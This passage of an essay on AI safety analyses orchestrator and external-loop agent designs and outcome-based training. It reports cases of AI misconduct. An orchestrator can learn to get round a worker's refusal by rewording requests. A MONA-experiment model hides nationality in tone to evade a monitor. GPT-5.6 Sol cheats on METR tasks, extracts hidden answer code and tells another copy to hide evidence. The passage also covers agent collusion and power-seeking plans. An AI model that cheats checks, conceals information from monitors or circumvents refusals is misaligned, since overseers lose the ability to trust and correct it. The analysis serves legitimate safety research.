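Moonshot's results are harder to interpret, because much of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp came from the single agent running out of context. The swarm scored 78.4 per cent and the same model working alone scored 60.6, a difference that *Kimi K2.5* presents as a gain of 17.8 points. A single agent that clears its history whenever the conversation gets too long scored 74.9, which is 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts at once, the swarm led by 6.3 points, and on Moonshot's in-house test it led by 16.7.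 The saving in time is clearer, since the swarm reached a given score on WideSearch three to four and a half times as fast as a single agent.

The orchestrator can make very few decisions. On BrowseComp, Moonshot limited it to 15 steps and each subagent to 100. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for the whole swarm, and the company has since announced 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

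### Where the pressure falls

Both training schemes are versions of one objective, which in simplified form is

J(*θ*) = E[ R(*τ*) − *λ* C(*τ*) ]

Here *θ* is the orchestrator's weights. A run, *τ*, is everything that happens between the user's question and the final answer, including the briefs and the reports. R(*τ*) is the score of the final result, and C(*τ*) is the amount of money, time or steps the run uses. *λ* sets how much score is worth giving up to reduce C(*τ*) by one unit. E is the average over many tasks and over the chance variation between runs. Training adjusts *θ* to make J as large as possible.

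Moonshot's version replaces the subtraction with a limit on critical steps, and NVIDIA's version counts costs only in successful runs. *E³-Orch* (2026), a related system, is closer to the simple form. It rewards task performance, penalises cost, and adds a reward for well-formed, executable plans. It too updates only the orchestrator's weights and treats the models that carry out the plan as part of the environment.

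To improve J, the training software runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average. It then adjusts *θ* to make the orchestrator's choices in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt gets a single score, so the adjustment reinforces every brief the orchestrator wrote in a successful attempt, including any that contributed nothing. Over thousands of tasks, the effect on useless choices should average out.

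The workers affect J, because a better worker produces better results, but their weights aren't part of *θ*. Suppose a worker at the plant keeps misreading the humidity log. Training can't correct the worker, but it can make the orchestrator more likely to ask for the figures in another form, check them with a second worker, or try a different model. A worker's fault is an obstacle between the orchestrator and the result, and training rewards whatever gets past it. This closely resembles the pattern Soares described. The orchestrator's tendency to get past obstacles is spread over its weights, so an engineer can't read it the way they can read the selection rule in AlphaEvolve's code.

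A worker might also refuse a request for a good reason. If the refusal makes the run fail, J counts it the same as a misread log, and rewording the request or dividing it into harmless-looking pieces would count as an improvement. Whether an orchestrator learns to do this depends on whether such refusals occur in its training tasks and on whether the developers add a penalty for getting round them, which the objective as written lacks.

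Freezing a worker stops new training pressure but doesn't remove the effects of earlier training, so a frozen worker can still be driven. Moonshot's subagents come from earlier stages of K2.5's own training, and some stages of that training also reward results. NVIDIA's orchestrator likewise calls models that other companies trained by their own methods. Developers can also freeze the main model and train a helper beneath it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes search agents whose reward depends on whether a frozen model answers correctly from the documents they found. This design puts the training pressure on the component that chooses what to look at, and that choice is also a control decision.

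An orchestrator can also be trained without reinforcement learning. *AOrchestra* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good work. It separately improves the orchestrator's prompt by having another model study past runs and suggest edits that balance performance against cost. These edits are still based on results, but they change instructions that a person can read. *AgentOrch* trained five models on 3,000 recipes, each with a complete reference workflow. Imitation improved all five models, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards helped only some of them.

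For routine work, then, developers may be able to train a competent orchestrator by imitation, without rewarding it for outcomes. But imitation needs good examples, and writing them requires knowing what a good workflow looks like. Few such examples exist for open-ended inquiries, while the results are sometimes easy to score. Developers are therefore most tempted to reward outcomes on these tasks, which are also the ones designers wanted a model to plan.

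### Aims beyond the task

This is the clearest case of relocation. The designers keep the worker models on short, bounded questions, but they have a second model make the control decisions and reward it for results. If the purpose of directing an inquiry from outside was to avoid having any trained component that pursues an outcome, training the orchestrator this way defeats that purpose.

How dangerous that makes the orchestrator is a separate question. In training, NVIDIA's model gets at most 50 turns on a task, and nothing that happens after the task affects its score. A system can learn to be very persistent within such a limit without acquiring goals that extend beyond it, just as a chess program has no goals beyond the game. If an orchestrator reliably finds the cause of a fall in yield, that shows that it seeks that result during the run, but not that it wants the plant to prosper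 or would resist someone who cancelled the inquiry.

There is also some evidence that the user still sets the direction. Su and colleagues told their orchestrator which tools a user preferred, or how much the user minded delay, and scored how well its choices matched those preferences. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 46.7 for this, compared with 40.2 for the best of the other models, and it also led on the two other tests. A user can therefore change part of what the orchestrator pursues by changing a sentence. But they had trained it to follow such preferences, and a preference for private search over web search is only a mild test of obedience.

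The worry is that the training doesn't specify what the orchestrator learns to pursue. An orchestrator in the habit of answering the user's question earns the same reward as one in the habit of getting a high score by any available route, on every task where the two habits lead to the same behavior. Spurious parallelism is a small, harmless example of a case where they differ, and Moonshot noticed it because someone was watching how many subagents the orchestrator created and what they did. The formula for J doesn't show which habit a given model has acquired. A more informative test would give an orchestrator the same inquiry before and after reward training, tell both versions halfway through that the user no longer wants the answer, and count how often each continues.

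Designers can also limit what an orchestrator decides. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) puts a model in charge of a research team and lets it choose the questions, but leaves several other decisions to code. The code caps the number of subagents at 16 and turns those that finish a task into reviewers, whether or not the orchestrator asks for a review. It also controls when the inquiry can end, by withholding the tool that sends the final report until the orchestrator passes a series of gates. One gate waits for the outstanding tasks to finish or for a time limit to expire.

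A developer could also make the orchestrator weak. NVIDIA's has 8 billion weights and relies on frozen models for nearly all its knowledge. With a design like this, the developer could train only the small model for results, and people or software could inspect every request it sends to the others. That looks safer than Moonshot's arrangement, in which the orchestrator has a trillion weights. But the protection is limited, because a small orchestrator can get a plan from a large model. If it then follows that plan step by step, the system combines a component that learned to seek the result with one that can work out how to get it, even if neither can do both.

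## Whether the model stays undriven inside each step

A small orchestrator that gets its plans from a large model is only as safe as that model. Direction by a person, a search program or a task decomposition is likewise safe only if the worker model answers each request and pursues nothing further. This condition can fail if a single request leaves the worker a lot to decide, or if training has taught it to push towards results.

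### Five minutes or eight hours

Suppose finding the cause of the plant's drop in yield takes 40 hours of skilled work. An external loop could assign this work in 480 five-minute steps or five eight-hour steps.

| | Five-minute steps | Eight-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| A typical request | Compare humidity on the day and night shifts in week three | Find out whether materials explain the fall in yield |
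| What to look at | The loop attaches the log | The worker picks from all the plant's records |
| How much effort to spend | The request leaves little to decide | The worker divides the day among possible causes |
| What counts as progress | The loop compares each answer with earlier ones | The worker follows some leads and drops others |
| When to restate the problem | The loop can do so after any answer | The worker may do so at any time, the loop only at the end of the day |

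The loop's code could be the same for short and long steps. It sends a request, waits, reads the answer and sends the next request. But if the inquiry needs about one control decision every five minutes, the loop makes all 480 decisions when the steps are short. When each step lasts eight hours, the loop makes only five and the worker model makes the other 475. The worker is then a self-directed agent for eight hours at a time, even if a fixed program calls it. Between long steps, the loop also depends on the worker's own report, which may leave out the leads it dropped.

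Most steps in everyday coding are still short, with the news site The Decoder reporting that the median work step in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and has stayed fairly stable. But the longest steps are growing. The 99.9th percentile of step length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic also found that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the model keeps succeeding, users have a good reason to lengthen the steps, and longer steps contain more of the control decisions.

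### How training can teach persistence

Outcome-based training rewards a model for the final result of a task. Suppose a developer trains a worker on long fault-finding tasks, and in one of them the humidity log is missing. In one attempt the model reports that it can't answer, and scores 0. In another it estimates the humidity from the air-conditioning records, finds the fault and scores 1. As with an orchestrator, training then makes the model more likely to work around the missing log. The obstacles differ across thousands of tasks, but in all the successful attempts the model carried on despite them.

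The effects of this training are in the model's weights, so later putting the model in a loop of five-minute questions doesn't remove them, though it gives the model less room to be persistent.

Outcome rewards are common in training current models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers train models for mathematics and coding using programs that check the outcome. These are also among the subjects where people most want to use a model as a worker.

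OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks could solve hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests, doing further alignment work and setting up monitoring of whole runs. These failures fit the account of training above but don't prove it, because a model that runs for longer has more chances to go wrong even if it is no more persistent than others.

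Outcome-based training can also teach reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted small grid-based safety tests into text for language models that reason before they act. It found that further reinforcement learning did not correct the models' reward hacking. The paper concludes that the problem comes from optimising a stand-in for the real goal with a capable model, rather than from particular training choices.

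Process-based training tries to avoid both problems by rewarding each step for how good it looks to an evaluator, regardless of what it leads to. For example, the evaluator might judge whether the worker's proposal to open the air-conditioning records is sensible, without waiting to see whether it produces the answer. But if the training software adds the step scores together, the model can still learn to take a step because it makes a later score easier to get.

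### MONA: optimising one step at a time

The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to remove that incentive, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets an undeserved reward through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that maximises the expected value of

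*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for that step, the later terms are the rewards for later steps, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

*r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval)

The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

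Suppose the plant's model works in two steps. It writes a test for repairs to the production line, then proposes a repair, which is scored on that test. The overseer gives a thorough test 0.8, and repairs then score 0.5 on average. An easy test gets only 0.6, but every repair passes it and scores 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning with *γ* set to 1 adds the two scores, which gives 1.3 for the thorough test and 1.6 for the easy one, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA uses only the overseer's 0.8 and 0.6 to train the test-writing step, so the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only has to think the thorough test is somewhat better, and doesn't have to realise that the easy one is a trick.

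Farquhar and colleagues also prove a formal version of this. Under MONA, a model has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward, including by impressing the overseer, but no incentive to influence later ones.

They tried the method in three artificial settings, giving both kinds of training the same rewards at each step. The only difference was whether later rewards affected what the model learned about earlier steps.

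In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, some of which shared the same right answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. However, they had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this subtly affected the learning.

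The second setting is closer to an external loop, because one step passes a text to the next. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

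With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the text. For one pair of applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and wrote that the English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without the information, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

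So a worker can steer a later call through a summary that looks harmless to readers. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, each move loses 0.01, and the round ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but a planner can earn nearly twice as much by pushing a box in front of the camera first and then putting both boxes in the hole. The planner didn't block the camera with MONA's horizon of one step, but was more likely to with longer horizons. When the researchers made the approval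 scores noisier, the planner needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which it finished without blocking the camera.

### What MONA gives up, and where it stops working

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, since it doesn't try to maximise the total. In the loan setting, the lost reward was only what the model could have gained by using nationality. The loss is more serious when a model could have found an excellent plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. MONA would have great difficulty teaching such a move, because an overseer would have rated it poorly.

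They still expect that MONA could perform better than humans, partly because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing and carrying it out. But they did not measure how much performance it loses on realistic work, and they advise against using it for present systems, recommending better monitoring first. Someone who uses a current commercial model as a worker therefore can't assume that its developer trained it this way.

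Trying to improve the approval scores by having another model finish the task and checking the result can backfire. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make each decision from the rewritten text and used its result as the approval score. The frozen model responded to the tone of the text, so the model in training learned to supply the right tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Asking better forecasters could fail in the same way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve of it.

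MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could use the second step to write a program that lists the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Reading a humidity log is a step of that size. If the developer treats an eight-hour investigation as one step and rewards the report at the end, training within that step is outcome-based again, and the model can learn to choose an easy test in the second hour and pass it in the seventh.

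Removing the incentive for a behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might still hack its rewards over several steps because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

### What a small model does in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in both a model's behaviour and its internal states. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, to reach a goal square on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. They showed it the whole grid, had it choose one move at a time, and compared its moves with the shortest route.

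The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its moves depended on the task, not a quirk of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The model also went for useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these attempts, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text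 that keys matter in games, and that the instruction in the prompt doesn't always override this.

Strictly speaking, this model doesn't count as undriven, because something other than the request influences the direction of its inquiry. But the influence is weak, and nothing suggests that the key serves a further aim.

The researchers trained *probes*, small networks trained to read information from the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The probes correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares and placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against the grid decoded by the probes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many apparent mistakes were good moves towards a goal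 that the model had located slightly wrongly. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the decoded one.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, it was better at predicting the next move (66 per cent, up from 42) but worse at predicting long sequences.

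The scaffold requested a single move, but the model's internal state already held a rough plan for several. Splitting an inquiry into small requests doesn't ensure that the model plans only for the current one, particularly if the prompt mentions the overall goal, as it did here. Withholding the goal gives the model less information to plan with.

The evidence is limited because being able to read a plan in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal states, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They describe the causal link as an open problem.

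### A model that cheats on long tasks

METR (2026) provides evidence about more capable models from its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, as Anthropic notes in a passage quoted by the newsletter Latent Space. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. A time horizon is therefore a rough guide to how large a step somebody could hand to a worker.

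METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

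| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks don't support reliable estimates in the range of hundreds of hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR believes, based on other evidence, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its best competitors.

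An undriven worker would either solve the task as set or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol often used forbidden methods to get the result, so its behaviour was outcome-seeking, at least within a task. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scoring code through its selection rule, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol found and used such gaps itself. An external loop that gives such a model a long step and checks the result automatically is open to the same kind of exploitation as METR's tests.

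METR adds that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how much a model cheats. A designer can therefore probably reduce cheating, but a low rate under one set of prompts is weak evidence about the rate under another.

OpenAI shared some incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was open enough to detect, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

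Designers of external loops often also assume that separate calls have no common purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concerns a case in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately pursued a shared aim. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. It is plausible but so far unproven that outcome-based training caused the misbehaviour.

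### A habit, or a tendency that grows with competence

On one reading of this evidence, a model has many habits of pursuing goals, and the context determines which of them it uses. Drexler defends a version of this view in *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026. Evolution kept the organisms that survived, so everything an animal can do developed to serve survival and reproduction. Machine learning keeps the settings that reduce errors on a task, without measuring whether the system itself survives. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a model applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. It can behave like a person who wants power or fears death because it has learned from what such people wrote, but he regards this behavior as a pattern that context triggers and developers can change.

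Drexler grants that reinforcement learning can produce more goal-directed systems. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices in training and design. Even then, he argues, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He also says that he only has to show that some capable systems can remain steerable, whereas his opponents have to show that all of them become dangerous. This is a fair point about what can be built, but it is less useful to someone choosing a worker model today, who needs to know whether that particular model is steerable.

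Other defenders of the first reading talk of *shaped cognition*. In their view, training has taught a coding model to do the sort of thing that produces good code, rather than to work out which action makes it most likely that the software will exist. Such a model could follow an argument that taking over more computers would help it finish, yet not act on it, because nothing in its training shaped it to act on arguments of that kind. Much human expertise works like this. An experienced engineer often goes straight to the likely fault without calculating the consequences of every test she could run. The useless keys fit this view well, since a model that weighed each move by its consequences would have walked past them.

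On the other reading, original research takes more than habit, because a model has to keep finding new ways to reach its target. Defenders of shaped cognition can accept this and reply that a model can pursue a goal when a task calls for it without pursuing one goal everywhere. Their critics think this middle position is unstable, because training that rewards solutions will remove habits that distract a model from its task, and a capable enough model might notice and correct such habits itself. They expect the separate habits to merge into more lasting goals as models become more capable.

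This explains why training would keep a model on its task until the task is done. As with a reward-trained orchestrator, it doesn't explain why the model would care about anything afterwards. Developers currently reward models over episodes of days at most, which favours habits that lead to reward within that time. The reply weakens as episodes get longer, and weakens further if people want models to run research programmes that last for months.

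None of the experiments settles the matter. Cheating varies with the prompt, which suggests habits that depend on context. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, as one might expect if the tendency grew with competence, but one model can't establish a trend, and it differed from earlier models in its training as well as its ability. Arghal and colleagues tested a single small model, so their results can't show what changes with scale.

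The two interpretations make nearly the same prediction for an eight-hour step with a score at the end, because the context itself encourages the model to pursue the score, but they differ about the five-minute step. If goal pursuit is a habit that depends on context, a plain request to read a humidity log shouldn't trigger it. If it is a stable tendency, a worker that knows the purpose of the inquiry might bias its reading towards the answer that would let the inquiry succeed. A researcher could adapt the loan experiment to check this, giving the worker the same log many times, changing only which cause would count as success in the prompt, and seeing whether its humidity reading changes.

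## Whether the whole system still seeks outcomes

Suppose the worker model passes that check and reads the humidity log the same way whichever cause would count as success. Suppose too that the plant keeps its steps to five minutes. Forty hours of such steps can still end with the right cause, even though the supplier withheld its data and the laboratory had no free slot. No single answer explains how the inquiry got past those obstacles. According to the *relocation argument*, the external loop has moved the outcome-seeking to another part of the system without removing it. People put the argument in different ways, but it has roughly these steps:

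1. A hard inquiry needs repeated correction towards its result.
2. Something has to make those corrections.
3. If the worker model doesn't make them, the external loop does.
4. So the worker and the loop together seek the outcome.

### Where the corrections come from

Soares uses chess to argue that correction is needed. Nobody can build a chess oracle that prints all its moves before the game, because a plan covering every possible reply would be impossibly large. Planning a series of biology experiments in advance is even harder, because a surprising result may change the concepts the biologist thinks with, and she would have to do that rethinking beforehand for every possible result. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing such a plan into "do the experiment, then think about what comes out".

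Soares concludes that four things can happen when an oracle is asked for a plan to do something hard. It may find no plan, run out of time or memory, print a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, or need to see each new observation and suggest one move at a time, as a worker model does in an external loop. He thinks that calling this last kind of system an oracle is false comfort, because somebody still has to make sure its moves lead somewhere good. His critics see no reason why asking for a good action after each surprise is more dangerous than asking once. Even if they are right about each answer, the series of answers may still lead somewhere bad.

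A system needs to correct its course when something unexpected happens, not because the task is long. Cognizant's system made over a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi without checking whether it was getting closer to the end. It used voting to correct a great many errors, but only errors in choosing the next move.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) examines the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long autonomous tasks. The researchers wrote simple tests of such abilities and compared the scores with results on SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in software. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and three other tests correlated at over 0.8. These results are preliminary. They don't show that adaptability causes the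 success, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. They also don't show whether a system could get its adaptability from the software around the model.

Almost everyone would agree that something has to make the corrections, but it need not be a mind. Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, which sets out his definition, includes writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing among its examples of tasks that AI handled badly. One answer to him is that a novelist can decide how the story ends, write it down, and check the note whenever she plants a hint. The note doesn't want anything, yet it keeps chapter 2 consistent with chapter 30, and she could give it to a different writer for each chapter.

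The same thing can happen in software. Suppose the plant replaces its program with three lines of code that repeatedly copy the sentence "Find out why the yield fell" into a prompt, add everything learned so far, and ask the worker what to do next. The code would run equally well with a sentence about lost luggage, and the worker remembers nothing between calls. The target is in the text, and the system is persistent only because the code keeps giving the worker that text. The system can therefore make corrections through the way it joins one answer to the next, even if neither the loop nor the worker holds the goal.

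With that amendment, the conclusion follows from Soares's behavioural definition of wanting, so easily that critics are suspicious. A language model asked how to achieve X despite some obstacle will suggest a way. If it is connected to software that carries out the suggestion, the combined system wants X by definition, and it would want Y if asked for Y instead. But arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't choose or can't detect, so critics object that it would be cheating to prove the weak kind of wanting and then warn about the strong kind. Soares's defenders reply that he claimed only that wanting goes with ability on long tasks, and that whether people can see and control the wanting is a separate question. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the relocation argument can succeed without showing that the combined system is dangerous.

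### A box round the model and its scaffold

One version of the argument, from a forum discussion, starts with a language model that has no goals. Examining the model's inputs and outputs alone reveals nothing worrying. But if a scaffold repeatedly prompts the model to advance some process, the two together may fit a worrying description of wanting, even though the model hasn't changed.

The commenter adds that developers have a reason to build systems that get past more obstacles, because such systems are more useful. As problems get more complicated, people have to hand more of this work to the systems to remain efficient. After enough rounds of this, the system might have a dangerous ability to bring about results, even though nobody ever trained a network with goals about the outside world. The commenter was trying to state the opposing side's case fairly but didn't agree with it. They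 believed that strong forces work against such a spiral and that language models make it easier to avoid.

The point about boxes is correct but not very alarming, since even the plant's forty-call program fits the description. The prediction about developers is more alarming, and it has some support because coding agents are taking longer steps and people are reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

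### Soares's dilemma

Soares raised a sharper objection to Drexler's plan for AI services. If developers split a system into services, he expects that either the parts will miss "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one part will have enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem. That problem is how to get a capable AI system to pursue what people intend. At the plant, the inquiry fails unless some part can work out that the question should be about board design, and that part is the one to worry about.

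davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, considered how this dilemma applies to an open agency design. He accepted that one part would be powerful. In the design he described, that part does the engineering, and people direct it by writing formal specifications and having software check its work against them. He expected the scientific stage before it to consist mostly of consolidating what people already know. He also granted that such a design avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer for ever. He saw the design as a compromise, justified by a lack of time and theoretical progress.

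A critic replied that the central problem, which is less ambitious and harder to avoid, is to build a system that gains understanding people don't yet have, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing people. If the task needs new science, somebody has to write the specification before anyone understands what it should say. The engineer had the same difficulty on a small scale when her question changed in the second week.

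Drexler responds to the dilemma by arguing that separate roles need not be weak. *Reframing Superintelligence* had assumed that specialised services would come from specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of that report, he observes that a single general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. A system with broad ability can therefore do a narrow job. This is a good answer to the charge that services must be too weak, but it doesn't address the worry that a strong part brings its own alignment problem. For that, Drexler relies on the limits of the task and on checks by other parts.

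He argued earlier that a single agent with general ability would be more complex than a system of services. He now says this argument is significantly weaker, though not defeated, because a single language model turned out to be able to do so much. He also thinks general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people will probably build them.

### Searching for a plan that works

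*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* places the problem in the search for a plan. It paraphrases a conversation in which the researcher John Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. At this point, nobody has chosen a plan or done anything.

Most of the plans fail. Wentworth argues that most of those likely to work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult project. Human values take far more information to specify than "acquire resources" does, so most such plans ignore or damage things that people care about. An oracle that only prints the most promising plan may therefore print a dangerous one. The user could inspect the plans and reject the bad ones, but she would have to recognise them, and she might have to reject an enormous number before finding one that was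 both effective and acceptable.

If this is right, neither an undriven worker nor a readable loop gives much protection on a hard enough problem, because the search itself produces the dangerous plan. The plant has a mild version of this problem. Loosening the tester's limits is an effective way to raise the share of boards that pass the final test, and a model with no goals of its own can suggest it.

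People steer only weakly when all they do is choose among finished plans. Picking one of 100 plans conveys about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of information about the chooser's preferences. Picking one of four billion, more than anyone could read, conveys about 32 bits, enough to encode four characters of text. A detailed plan has thousands of characters, so nearly all its content comes from whatever generated it. People can convey more through repeated feedback, since 100 choices between two versions can convey up to 100 bits.

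In the discussion of the post, a critic replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. The same argument can be made about beating a grandmaster at chess, yet chess programs do that without acquiring anything. It probably also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The critic granted, for the sake of argument, that it works for taking over the galaxy. As stated, the argument gives no reason to class curing cancer with the dangerous tasks.

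Some replied that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. Others said that chess programs are safe only because their programmers fully described the moves they can consider. A more general system, asked for the surest way to win, might tell a player to ask her grandmaster opponent about a trip to Madrid, hinting that she knows about an affair. The critic agreed that a powerful, highly agentic system would misbehave on almost any task, but asked whether the *first* system able to do a given task would have to be like that. Evolution shaped humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for mathematics or science, so a machine might overtake people at research while remaining much worse than them at gaining power.

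The critic has the stronger case for systems that are only just good enough for a task. The argument about the list also has a gap, because a language model learned from what people have written and so doesn't pick evenly from all the plans that would work. Drexler notes that such models already contain a usable picture of what people approve of. But selection can move a search away from that starting point, as it did when AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scoring code. So the argument is more worrying for a loop that runs a long, strong search than for one that asks a few questions.

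### Bounded tasks and rival critics

Drexler doesn't dispute that a system pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. AI researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals* because they help with almost any such goal. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), he argues that bounded tasks don't create these incentives. An assignment with a deadline and a budget is not open-ended, and using more resources than necessary counts as doing it badly. His 2023 review adds that developers can limit an objective in space, time and scope, and penalise the system for side effects. A more powerful optimiser would then be better at staying within those limits.

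Suppose the plant gives its system ten days and £5,000 to find the cause, and forbids any change to the line. Taking over the supplier would then be absurdly wasteful. The system still seeks the cause, and will try other routes within those limits, so the limits don't refute the relocation argument. They reduce what the system might do to reach its goal. Anyone who builds a single self-directed agent can set the same limits, so they aren't an advantage of dividing the work.

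A series of bounded tasks can also be less bounded as a whole. The plant may renew its inquiry every quarter and each time keep the version of the system that found the most faults. In the 2023 review, Drexler concedes that even when every service has a bounded goal, convergent instrumental goals "will still tend to emerge as evolutionary, system-level tropisms". A tropism is a tendency that needs no intention, such as a seedling's bending towards light. He adds that competition between AI systems encourages agent-like tendencies and that they can evolve quickly. This is close to the relocation argument, with the outcome-seeking moved to the market that determines which services survive.

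Another worry is that the parts might cooperate against their users. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler republishes his 2019 argument that designers can prevent this.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins it |
| They share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
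| Any two can communicate | Information flows through a few narrow channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly | Each decision stands alone |
| They all know the circumstances | They don't share that knowledge |

Drexler points out that useful systems tend towards the right-hand column anyway. Developers have several rival models propose answers because this gives better results, and they use varied critics because these catch more mistakes. A frozen model can treat each problem afresh. He concludes that people can get trustworthy results from components they don't trust individually.

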